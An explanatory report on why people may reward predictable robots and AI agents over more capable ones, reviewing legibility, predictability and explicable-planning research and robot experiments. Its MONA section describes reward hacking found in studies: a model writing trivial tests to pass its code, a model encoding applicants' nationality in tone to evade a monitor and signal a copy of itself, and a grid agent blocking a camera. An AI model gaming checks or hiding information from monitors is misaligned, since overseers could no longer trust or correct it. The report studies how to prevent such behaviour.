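# Why people reward predictable AI agents over more capable ones

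## What predictability means and why people might reward it

People who work with robots and AI systems often prefer an agent whose behaviour they can anticipate, sometimes over one that would do the task better. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) had a wheeled robot visit five points on a floor while a human partner tried to steer a small remote-controlled robot to the last three points before the wheeled robot reached them. One version of the wheeled robot took the shortest route. A second version took a longer route that was easier to guess after the first stop, and 12 of the 14 participants preferred the second version.

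That preference is easy to explain, because participants also succeeded more often with the longer route. It would be harder to explain why someone would choose the predictable agent even when they did worse with it. Whether and why people do this matters to engineers who design robots and to companies that train language models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, generally favours good judgment over strict rules and acknowledges that this sacrifices some predictability. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes default behaviours that let people anticipate what a model will do without writing detailed instructions.

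### Predictable in what sense

Predictability, in the narrow sense, is how well an observer who knows an agent's goal can anticipate its actions. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal from the agent's first actions. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, treat the two as inferences in opposite directions and illustrate the difference with handwriting. Friends who open someone's diary expect the everyday scrawl, so careful lettering would be more legible but less predictable.

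The same thing happens with a robot arm and two cups that stand close together. An observer who knows which cup the arm is going for expects a straight reach. If the observer doesn't know, a straight reach is ambiguous for much of its length, and an arm that swings out wide to the right reveals its target sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa's formulas for predictability and legibility assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Under that assumption, the most predictable reach is also the most efficient, and making the reach more legible adds distance.

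For Fisac and colleagues, a longer route can be the more predictable one, depending on when the partner makes the guess. Before the robot has moved, the shortest route is the best guess. After its first stop, though, several ways of finishing may be about equally short. In one of their layouts, the shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of 1, 2 and 3 open. A robot that starts at target 1 takes a slightly longer route but leaves only one sensible way to continue, through 2, 3, 4 and then 5. This still counts as predictability because the partner knew from the start that the robot meant to visit every target. In their kitchen example, a cook needs legibility to see that the household robot has picked up the knife to slice vegetables, and predictability to know which vegetable it will slice next.

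An action can also be unsurprising without being predictable. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes explicable behaviour, which fits at least one plan the observer had in mind, from predictable behaviour, which reduces the number of ways the plan could continue. For example, a taxi driver's left turn may seem reasonable to a passenger without helping them predict the next turn.

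The passenger probably still expects to arrive. This is outcome predictability, or how well someone can foresee whether an agent will succeed or fail, whatever steps it takes. The gap between predicting outcomes and predicting actions is widest with chess engines. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did. A weaker player therefore cannot predict every move, but the stronger the engine is, the more confident that player can be that it will win.

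If the engine were replaced by a machine that picks moves by lottery, with odds that match the observer's own guesses about what Deep Blue would play, the observer would be exactly as unsure of the next move as before, but would now bet on the machine to lose. The observer's earlier confidence in the result came from knowing what the engine was trying to do and how good it was at it. The principle has limits. In noughts and crosses, most adults know the best replies, so a perfect player's moves can be easy to predict. In harder domains, an observer without a computer has to give up some ability to predict actions to get play better than their own, which is one reason to expect that greater skill will sometimes come with less predictability.

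*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for ranking outcome predictability above performance, partly with an example of self-driving cars that all have the same average success rate, 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so its owner can learn which trips to refuse. That makes it more useful than another car whose failures follow no pattern that a simple model can find. Predictability can't be the whole aim, because a car that failed on every trip would be perfectly predictable. The paper's formal treatment therefore looks for a balance between predictability and performance.

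Perceived predictability is how well a person feels able to anticipate an agent, and the feeling can be wrong. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a questionnaire to measure it. They found that adding explanations to a system's output changed how predictable the system felt but not how well people predicted it, while adding randomness made people's predictions worse without changing how predictable the system felt. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that people who had to coordinate with a robot arm rated whichever motion was easiest to work with as the one they would have expected, even though another motion was more predictable by the planners' own definitions. A high predictability score on a questionnaire may therefore partly reflect how easy the agent is to work with.

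Competence is how well the agent does the task by itself, measured by score, accuracy, time or cost, and team performance is how well the person and the agent do it together. In the experiment with the five points, the robot that took the shortest route was more competent, but its team performed worse.

### What counts as a reward

People can reward an agent by rating it highly, choosing it as a partner, continuing to use it, or favouring it in preference labels. A preference label records a person's judgement that one AI output is better than another, and developers use these labels to train AI models. These rewards vary widely in how much they commit the person. A rating is a stated preference and has no consequences for the person who gives it. Choosing a partner for the next paid round is a revealed preference, because the person must then complete the round with that partner.

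Preference labels fall between the two, because the labeller chooses but somebody else usually gets the resulting model. These labels may also have the largest effect of the four, since training generalises from many labels to answers that no labeller saw. If labellers slightly favour the answers they expected, the model will shift towards such answers, even if its eventual users would have wanted the better ones.

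People don't always prefer the agent they do best with, and the same is true of ordinary software. Schuff and colleagues cite older usability research in which people consistently preferred an interface that slowed them down, and other work in which people preferred the slower of two input methods as long as it was no more than 20% slower. Predictability may have had nothing to do with either result. Sometimes, though, asking about preference adds hardly any information. When Dragan and colleagues asked participants which robot program they had been fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred, the answers were highly consistent, with a reliability coefficient of 0.91, so stating a preference may have been little more than another way to say that the program worked.

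### Three explanations

If people seem to favour the predictable agent, there are three possible explanations. They may want predictability for its own sake (a terminal value). They may want it because it usually comes with another good (a proxy). Or the method of asking or measuring may have produced the apparent preference (an elicitation artifact). Any mixture of these can hold for the same person, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when an experimenter changes the situation.

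If people value predictability for its own sake, they should still want it when foresight has no use. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* describes decision theory's traditional, instrumental view that information is worth only what a person can gain by acting on it. On this view, a person should pay a clairvoyant $100 to reveal the direction of stock prices only if they expect the tip to earn more than $100, and should pay nothing for a tip they can't act on. The equivalent for an AI partner would be a task in which the person has nothing to adapt, no way to intervene and no risk to avoid. If they still gave something up to know what the agent will do next, their choice would be hard to explain on the instrumental view.

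People do seem to value some useless foresight, and participants in *When knowledge hurts* even accepted pain to learn the result of a lottery early. But this is weaker evidence for a terminal value than it looks, because such behaviour has several possible explanations. *To know or not to know?*, a review of similar behaviour in animals, suggests that they may have a real drive to reduce uncertainty, that they may enjoy the arrival of good news, or that mechanisms that evolved for useful information may also respond to useless information in a laboratory. The last possibility is a problem for experiments with robots, because a person who has learned over a lifetime that unpredictable machines cause trouble won't drop the habit just because predictability doesn't matter during a twenty-minute experiment. A preference that disappears when foresight loses its use is therefore strong evidence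 against a terminal value, while one that persists is only moderate evidence for it, though stronger if the person has had plenty of time to learn that foresight brings no benefit.

If people value predictability as a proxy for some other good, they should value it less when they can get that good another way. Safety is the obvious candidate. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists earlier studies in which legible motion made people feel safer, more comfortable and more trusting, so in everyday experience legibility and these feelings occur together. An experimenter can separate safety from legibility by putting a barrier between the worker and the robot arm. If people preferred legible motion because it made them feel safe, that preference should then fade.

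The preference for predictability should also grow with the stakes. Askell and colleagues apply this reasoning when they reserve firm rules largely for cases where errors would be so harmful that predictability becomes critical. But the effect depends on which stakes rise. If an accident would do more harm, someone who reads predictability as a sign of safety should prefer it more strongly. Someone with a fixed taste for predictability should give it up more readily when a high score pays more, because keeping it means forgoing more money.

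People may reward predictability as a proxy for coordination or control, as well as for safety. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) ties effective coordination to teammates' ability to predict one another. If people prefer predictable agents for the sake of coordination, they should stop favouring agents with guessable habits once a display shows them the agent's next step. Predictability also helps with control, because someone who knows what an agent is about to do can stop it in time. If that is the reason for the preference, a reliable veto should make it much weaker. OpenAI puts "predictable and controllable" side by side in its account of defaults.

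People may also reward predictability because they take it as a sign of skill. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) found in an experiment with human participants that people associate consistency with skill and value it for that reason. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) hints at the same for machines. When the experimenters varied a robot's predictability, people's trust in its performance changed, but the study found no significant effect on moral trust. This fits the idea that people see predictability as a sign of ability better than the idea that they see it as a sign of good intentions, although a null result in one experiment is weak evidence. A natural test would be to show people an agent's track record, since they would then have less need to guess its ability from its predictability.

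If a preference is an artifact of the study's design, it should change with the wording, the order or the incentives. Asking participants whether the robot was "surprising" just before asking whether it was good suggests an answer. Practice can also influence preferences. Dragan and colleagues had their robot move predictably in the practice round, which helped lead participants to expect that motion, so a later preference for it would have been partly a preference for the familiar. In their study, legible motion did better anyway. Incentives are the hardest of the three tests to interpret. If a preference vanishes as soon as money depends on the score, participants may never have held it, or they may have liked predictability but valued the money more. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with a series of small, increasing prices, but not with a single large bonus.

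### When a preference costs something

This matters only if people give something up for predictability, and many studies that appear to show a sacrifice don't. The person must lose team performance or pay, so a less efficient path for the agent is not enough. In the experiment by Fisac and colleagues, the robot travelled the extra metres and its human partners benefited overall. The legible motion that Dragan and colleagues studied was also less efficient, but it made the collaboration more fluent.

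A less accurate agent may be more useful if its errors are predictable. *Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014) studied company managers who forecast their own firms' earnings, and found that managers whose errors were consistent had more influence on investors and analysts, even after allowing for accuracy. If one manager's forecast is always five cents too low and another's is within two cents, sometimes above and sometimes below, the second manager is more accurate. But an investor who has noticed the pattern can add five cents to the first manager's forecast and get the exact figure. That investor gets better information from the first manager, and so gives up nothing by preferring the less accurate one.

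A player who is paid by the point would clearly sacrifice earnings by choosing the partner with whom they score fewer points. But if they wrongly believed that the predictable partner wins more, they lost money by mistake, and the loss doesn't show how much they value predictability. The spread of points also matters, because a player might accept a lower average to avoid an occasional disastrous score. That player wants predictable outcomes, which is different from wanting to foresee the partner's moves.

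The choice of agents can make the result even harder to interpret. A common comparison is between a rule-based agent, which follows hand-written rules, and a learned agent, whose behaviour comes from training. The two are likely to differ in speed, style and the kinds of mistakes they make, as well as in how easily a person can anticipate them. If people give up points by choosing the rule-based agent, any of these differences could be the reason.

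## How an agent plans for a human observer, and what it costs

For a robot to move in ways that people can anticipate, its planning software needs a model of what people expect. The usual model comes from developmental psychology. Infants show surprise when someone's action makes no sense as a way to reach a goal, and psychologists explain this with the principle of rational action: observers expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa turned the principle into a formula. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the more a path costs, the less an observer expects it. Fisac and colleagues apply the same idea to whole plans, with a number β for how strictly the observer expects efficiency:

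P(plan) = exp(−β × cost of the plan) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all plans that reach the goal

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1, the observer considers a plan about 2.7 times less likely for each extra unit of cost. If β is close to 0, the observer expects the agent to ignore cost, so every plan seems about equally likely. If β is very large, the observer is sure that the agent will take the lowest-cost plan.

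An agent's most efficient plan is also its most predictable one only if the agent and the observer agree on what counts as efficient. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected HERB, a two-armed robot, to reach for an object, each described a different path. A planner that optimises for something nobody else has in mind will be efficient without being predictable.

### Showing the goal early

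Efficiency also falls short when the observer doesn't know the goal, as with the robot arm and the two cups that stand close together. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, the observer asks how much of a detour the movement so far would be if the arm were going for each cup:

P(goal, given the movement so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal)

detour = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

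Here P(goal) is how likely the observer thought that goal before the arm moved, and ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose each cup takes 10 units of effort to reach and the observer initially considers both equally likely. If the arm heads straight for the right cup, then after using 4 units it needs 6 more to reach that cup and 6.2 to reach the left one. The detour is 0 for the right cup and 0.2 for the left, so the observer gives the right cup a probability of 0.55. If the arm instead swings out to the right, it has used 4.5 units and needs 6 more to reach the right cup but 7.5 to reach the left. The detours are now 0.5 and 2, and the probability of the right cup rises to 0.82. This path takes 10.5 units in total instead of 10, and an observer who already knew the goal would have considered it about 40% less likely than the straight one.

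Legibility and predictability conflict here because, to make its goal clear, the arm has to move in a way that would be inefficient for reaching the other cup, and this is usually slightly inefficient for reaching the right one too.

A path's legibility score is the probability of the true goal averaged over the movement, with more weight on the early moments. The planner starts from the most predictable path and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. The resulting motion looks exaggerated, much as an animator would draw it, although nobody programmed exaggeration in. The arm has to swing further when the cups are closer together. With three objects in a row and the middle one as the target, the straight reach is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. Near an obstacle, the planner may push the arm closer to it than people expect to show where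 the arm is going, so legibility can reduce the safety margin as well as efficiency.

The method can also make the path arbitrarily long. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and a simple cost function, moving the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score a little. This happens because the modelled observer compares only the goals on the list. By the formula, an arm that swings two metres to the right is almost certainly reaching for the right-hand cup, but a real person would start to wonder whether the robot was broken or doing something else.

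Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost and have the planner maximise legibility within that limit. They call the permitted paths a "trust region" because the model of the observer is only trustworthy there. Their tests with online participants supported the cap. Exaggerating the path beyond a moderate level brought no further benefit, and with a very loose cap people were more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. So even a planner built for legibility has to stay fairly predictable, or people can no longer tell from its movements where the robot is heading.

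### Making the rest of the plan easy to guess

An observer who knows the goal may still have to guess how the agent will finish. Fisac and colleagues define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t steps will correctly infer all the remaining ones:

t-predictability = exp(−β × cost of the true remainder) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible remainders

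If t is 0, the observer has seen nothing yet, and this is ordinary predictability.

In this example, β = 1 and the observer sees the first step of a plan. The lowest-cost plan costs 10, with 2 for the first step and 8 for the rest. After that step, the agent could also finish in two other ways, which cost 8.1 and 8.3. Because the three costs are so close, the observer guesses the true one with a probability of only about 0.38. A second plan costs 11, which is 10% more, but it is easier to predict. Its first step costs 4 and the rest costs 7, while the two alternatives from there cost 10 and 10.5, so the observer guesses correctly with a probability of about 0.93.

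Whether the second plan hurts the team depends on how much a correct guess saves. The plan raises the probability of a correct guess by 0.55 and takes one extra unit, so the team comes out ahead if each correct guess saves more than about 1.8 units. In the experiment with the five points on the floor, a wrong guess could ruin the whole attempt, so it isn't surprising that the longer route helped. If a correct guess saved only half a unit, the team would do worse with the second plan, and someone who still preferred it would be sacrificing team performance.

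The planner doesn't do this calculation. The formula leaves out the cost of the first step, because the observer has already seen that step and only has to predict the rest. A planner that maximised t-predictability alone would choose the second plan even if its first step cost 40. It would also pick a narrow passage over a wide one, as Fisac and colleagues point out for robot motion, because the narrow one leaves fewer ways to continue.

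Before the agent moves, the observer in the example still thinks the more efficient plan is 2.7 times as likely as the less efficient one, so the first step of the less efficient plan may surprise them. A plan designed for an observer who sees two steps can begin with two steps that look irrational. Fisac and colleagues suspect that giving some weight to every moment would work best in practice. The right weights would depend on when the partner has to commit to a guess.

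### When the observer is wrong about the agent

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), starts with an observer who, unlike those discussed so far, has an inaccurate idea of what the agent can do. A person asks a robot to darken a room. The robot could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest plan, but the person doesn't know about this trouble and expects it to use the blinds or the switch.

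*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) states the general condition for such surprises. The robot's best plan looks inexplicable when, by the human's own reckoning, it costs more than the plan the human would have thought best. In explicable planning, the robot departs from its best plan to narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues have it minimise a sum:

cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the human expects

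The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to bring its plan closer to the one the human expects. If α is 0.5, the robot will accept up to half a unit of extra cost for each unit closer. It makes this trade even if guessing correctly would not help the human in the task.

No one can directly observe the plan a human expects, so Zhang and colleagues had people watch plans one action at a time and label each action with any tasks it seemed to serve. A statistical model then learns to predict the labels for new plans. A plan's explicability can then be defined as the share of its actions that get at least one label.

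In their example, a rover has to put a resource into a storage area and observe two places. After picking up the resource, it drives towards one of the places, which the observer didn't expect but can still make sense of. Then it turns back, and this move gets no label because the observer can't connect it to any task. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, instead learned how people's labels depend on several measures of distance between the actual and the expected plan. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) adds that expectations change while people watch, so its planner scores each action against what the human would expect at that point.

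Matching expectations can also be dangerous. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot that hands a box to a person at a table. The person expects the robot to put the box down at the nearer of two spots, next to a cup. Knocking the cup over does no harm if it is empty, but if it is full, the spill could cause an electric shock, and the person may not be able to see that there is water in it. A robot that puts enough weight on the person's expectation will choose the nearer spot even when the cup is full.

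Changing α doesn't reliably solve this, because cost and distance are on different scales and the sum doesn't limit how much the robot may lose. Hanni and colleagues replace the sum with a constraint. The robot considers only behaviour that earns at least a fraction δ of the best achievable reward under its own, more accurate model. Among those options, it looks for the one that would earn the highest expected reward if the human's beliefs were true.

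They tested this in a small simulated world where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. The agent knows it won't slip, but the human thinks it might. The shortest route, along the edge, earns 94 points, and the longest detour earns 90. With δ at 90/94, or about 0.957, the agent may take any detour the human would like, but it can't do anything that risks a fall, which loses 100 points. The plan the human expects is too cautious here, and the agent gives up a few points to come closer to it.

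In a test with a physical robot, a person setting a table expected the robot to reach over and place a napkin beside the plate, which was risky because a vase of water stood in the way. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase, further from the person. With δ at 0.85, it drove its base round to the person's side and placed the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first. In both cases the napkin ended up where the person expected, though the robot didn't move as expected.

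"Safe" here means only that the bound keeps the robot's total reward close to the best achievable. It doesn't prevent accidents unless the designers penalised them heavily enough in the robot's model. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) extend the approach to agents that learn, and treat safety and explicability as separate properties, since expected behaviour can be either unsafe or overcautious. People may want predictability as a sign of safety, but the sign is least reliable when the robot's model includes a danger that the person doesn't know about, because the motion that looks most normal may then be the harmful one.

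### Training on steps that an overseer can approve

These planners compare an agent's possible plans with a model of what the human expects. An agent that writes software or uses a computer has too many possible plans to list. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead bring the human's judgement into training, with a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They designed it to prevent a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

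Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. The agent therefore learns any early step that pays off later, whether or not a human could say why it pays off. MONA changes what each step is trained for:

Ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. Because training optimises only for the short term, it gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that would benefit it several steps later. The agent can still learn long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight.

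In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies humans can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Other research tries to widen that area, while MONA gives the agent no incentive to leave it.

This demands less than strict predictability. The overseer only needs to recognize that a step is good, not predict it, and the agent may explain its reasons first. A MONA agent can therefore surprise its overseer with a new idea, as long as the idea makes sense once the overseer sees it.

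Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward in training, but its code did much better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

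In the second setting, a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide the information in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, which is roughly the best possible without nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

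The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the round as soon as it detected a block going in, so an agent could earn more by obstructing the camera's view and pushing in two blocks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data the original team released. The agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of rounds and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

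In these results MONA gave up a lot of training reward, but no performance that the designers wanted. In the coding task its code was better. In the loan task it lost about 30 percentage points, all of which had come from information the model wasn't supposed to use. On the grid it lost only the reward from cheating. None of these comparisons shows MONA giving up a plan that was both good and legitimate.

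The argument that MONA limits what an agent can learn rests on an example from outside the experiments. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn, because a human overseer wouldn't have approved it. They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of 2025, whose reward hacking people could still detect and correct. They proposed it for systems well beyond human ability, where they argue that people can no longer tell a brilliant strategy they don't understand from a harmful one that happens to score well.

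The size of the loss depends partly on how overseers decide what to approve. In the strictest version, they approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a looser version, they judge how useful the step would be if the agent carried on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this looser version to be right in many cases. Overseers could also consult a prediction market or a research team, but the resulting forecast might show a high reward without revealing that it comes from a trick.

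At the far end, the overseer rewards the outcomes it observes, which is the same as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues tested one step in this direction in the loan task. They based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten applications, and the model soon learned to signal an applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its text.

Human approval is expensive, so a practical system would probably have to learn to imitate it. Heath tried this on the grid. The best agent with learned approval never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of rounds. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and most of them hadn't learned the task. The low figure therefore doesn't show how much performance an agent loses by being foreseeable.

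### The growing cost of foreseeable steps

Two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues help show when MONA reduces performance. If the overseer's approval equals the true long-term value of each step under the best possible play, MONA finds the best plan. If the approval instead reflects how things would go if a particular expert took over after that step, the agent does at least as well as that expert and can do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the best plan.

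The difference between the two theorems explains why a demand for foreseeable steps can rule out a move like AlphaGo's. Some moves are strong only if the player follows them up correctly. An expert who imagines playing on from such a move but wouldn't find the follow-up will rate it as a mistake. The stronger the agent is relative to the expert, the more of its best moves depend on follow-ups the expert can't find, and the more of them this demand rules out.

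Long plans make this worse. Suppose the best plan has 20 steps and the overseer recognises the merit of each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The overseer then approves the whole plan about 36% of the time. With a probability of 0.8 per step, that falls to about 1%. Real judgements aren't independent, because someone who has understood the first half of a plan will often understand the second. Losing the best plan may also matter little if the overseer can follow another that is nearly as good. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, requiring plans that the overseer can follow doesn't worsen the agent's results, however strong the agent is.

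The grid experiment gives some direct evidence that a poorer judge makes the agent worse. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, agents trained on single steps did the task less reliably. Letting the agents optimise over several steps restored their performance, even with a lot of noise, but also made them more likely to learn to block the camera. So a weak overseer has to accept either a less capable agent or one whose plans are harder to check.

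The robot planners face a similar limit. Fisac and colleagues expect β to fall as tasks get harder, because people become worse at telling which plans are efficient. In the worked example, when β is 1, an agent that chooses a plan 10% less efficient raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.38 to 0.93. When β is 0.1, the same choice raises it only from 0.34 to 0.41. In hard tasks, the agent would have to give up much more efficiency to be as predictable.

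An agent can reduce the trade-off by explaining its steps, which can teach the overseer to recognise more of them, as long as the explanations are honest and the overseer can follow them. People can also reduce it by settling for being able to predict the outcome rather than the steps. Both approaches provide only some of the benefits of foresight, so whether people would be satisfied with them depends on why they wanted foresight.

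The theory can't establish how much people care about being able to anticipate a robot, because engineers choose how much performance the agent gives up. Every method here has a setting for this: the weight α, the cap on legible paths, the bound δ, or the number of steps over which training looks ahead.

Data from human raters could hide the same problem. A commenter on the blog post about MONA suggested telling raters to mark down any leap in reasoning they don't understand, even if it is correct. A model trained on those ratings would favour steps that people can follow, but the ratings would reflect the instruction at least as much as the raters' own wishes.

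A formula that accurately describes how people predict an agent may not describe what they like. In an online test by Fisac and colleagues, the formula's probabilities correlated strongly with how often people guessed correctly (r = 0.87). People who saw two steps before guessing tended to guess best with the robot that had planned for an observer who sees two steps, but they showed no clear preference for it, and many found its first two moves confusing or frustrating.

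## Experiments with robots

Researchers have to let people work with a robot to find out what they like, not only what they can predict. Dragan and colleagues set up a pretend tea shop where a two-armed robot fetched one of four coloured cups and a participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. In each round of four orders, participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups before the two back ones, so they had to work out its goal only on the first and third orders. The back cups stood closer together than the front ones, so the third order was the main test of whether participants could tell which cup the robot was reaching for.

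Each of the 18 participants did a practice round, then one round each with predictable, legible and functional motion. The functional motion often looked erratic because it came from a standard planner that tries random arm positions until it finds a path without collisions. The experimenters referred to the three types of motion only as "programs" so that participants wouldn't watch for differences in movement.

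The main measure was coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

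Although people knew the right cup sooner with legible motion, the total time until the last ingredient reached the tray didn't differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. In the videos, some people guessed the right cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which may explain the result. Still, 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion. If the two motions were equally fast, a split at least that uneven would turn up less than once in a hundred experiments. Legible motion probably saved the team a little time.

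Participants rated functional motion below predictable and legible motion on every questionnaire scale, including fluency, trust and comfort. Legible motion tended to score above predictable motion, but not reliably. Participants did distinguish between those two when asked directly which program was fastest, which was easiest and which they preferred, and 12 of the 18 preferred the legible one. One person liked the functional program best, and a couple thought it was the most intelligent. Several saw intentions in its random detours, and one said the robot "tricked me".

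So predictability in the narrow sense lost this contest to legibility.

### Expectations formed after the fact

The questionnaire asked participants whether they would have anticipated the reach if they had known the cup in advance, and whether the reach matched what they would have expected. They tended to give the legible motion the higher score, although the straight reach should have scored higher on these questions. Their ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91. Some called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient" and the straight one inefficient. Some even misremembered the straight reach as heading for the wrong cup at first.

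Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation and put it down to the ease of coordinating.

A follow-up study tested the idea online with 16 people. Participants watched a motion from the practice round, imagined how the robot would reach in the test situation, and then saw videos of the predictable and legible motions. They had no ingredients to fetch and no goal to guess, and about 70% of the time they chose the predictable motion as the better match for what they had imagined. The illusion therefore seems to depend on having to coordinate. The comparison is confounded, though, because participants in the follow-up also had to form their expectation before they saw either motion, which made it harder to revise afterward.

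Three design choices affect what the main experiment can show. The experimenters gave every motion the same duration, so the arm moved faster along the longer legible path. With a robot that had a fixed top speed, participants might have had to wait longer for legible motion. For the functional motion, the experimenters generated several paths and kept the least legible one, so its poor results show the effect of nearly misleading motion rather than that of a typical random planner. Participants also became familiar with predictable motion in the practice round, which makes the success of legible motion more convincing but weakens the comparison between predictable and functional motion.

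### Guessing a robot's route

Participants in the experiments by Fisac and colleagues knew the goal and had to guess the route, whereas those in the tea shop had to guess the goal. For the online experiment, the researchers recruited 242 people and excluded 42 who failed attention checks. The remaining 200 watched three robots on a screen, each of which had to visit five or six targets. One robot took the shortest route, one planned a route that would be easy to guess after its first stop, and one planned a route that would be easy to guess after its first two. Depending on their group, participants saw none, one or two of the stops and then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. They earned a bonus for doing well, $0.47 on average.

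People's preferences depended on how much of the route they had seen. Those who had to guess the whole route in advance preferred the robot that took the shortest one, and typically described it as "efficient" and "logical". One person who saw one or two stops compared the same robot to "a dysfunctional computer". People who saw one stop preferred the robot that had planned for one, and a participant wrote that "he thinks like me". The robots' routes were the same for every group, so people liked the robot that suited the guess they had to make, rather than responding to the efficiency or shape of a route as such.

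But guessing was the whole task, and participants earned money for it. They may have preferred the robot that was easiest to guess only because it helped them succeed. They also gave up nothing by preferring it, because the robot's short route did not in itself benefit them.

The group that saw two stops showed no clear preference, which looks like an exception. Frustration with the odd opening moves may not be the only reason. The robot that had planned for two stops was more accurate than the one that had planned for a single stop, but the difference was too small to be reliable, so participants had hardly any extra success to reward.

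In the in-person experiment, described at the start of the report, 14 people made four attempts with each robot. The researchers included some layouts on which online participants had guessed better with the shortest route, so they hadn't picked only layouts that favoured the predictable robot. Participants were more successful with the predictable robot, a statistically significant difference, and rated it 0.87 points higher on average.

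Taking the longer route didn't hurt the team's result, because only success or failure counted, and everyone received $10 regardless. A warehouse, by contrast, would pay for the extra battery charge and floor time. Fisac and colleagues don't report whether the two people who preferred the shortest route also did better with it. If so, every participant may have chosen the robot they did better with.

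### When clarity takes longer

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with robot arms that people with motor impairments can steer with a joystick or game controller. Making the arm's intentions clearer had a measurable drawback. The robot guesses which object the user wants and adds its own movement to theirs. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path doesn't reveal which one the robot has guessed, so the user keeps steering to be safe. Liu and colleagues made the arm exaggerate its path towards the guessed object, so that the user could either let go and leave the rest to the robot or correct it early.

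Fifteen people used a physical robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, five times with each version. Reaches with legible motion took 12% longer on average (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91), but people put 27% less effort into steering and rated how well they had collaborated with the robot at 8.17 out of 10, up from 5.28.

Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to showing that people favour a clearer robot even when it performs worse. Whether it did perform worse depends on how performance is measured. Participants took 1.2 seconds longer with it but spent over a quarter less effort steering, which could be worthwhile for someone who finds steering hard. Liu and colleagues write that users prefer the slower system, but participants rated the system after each reach and never chose between the versions. Ratings of intuitiveness and of collaboration correlated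 at 0.93, so participants may have answered both questions from a single overall impression.

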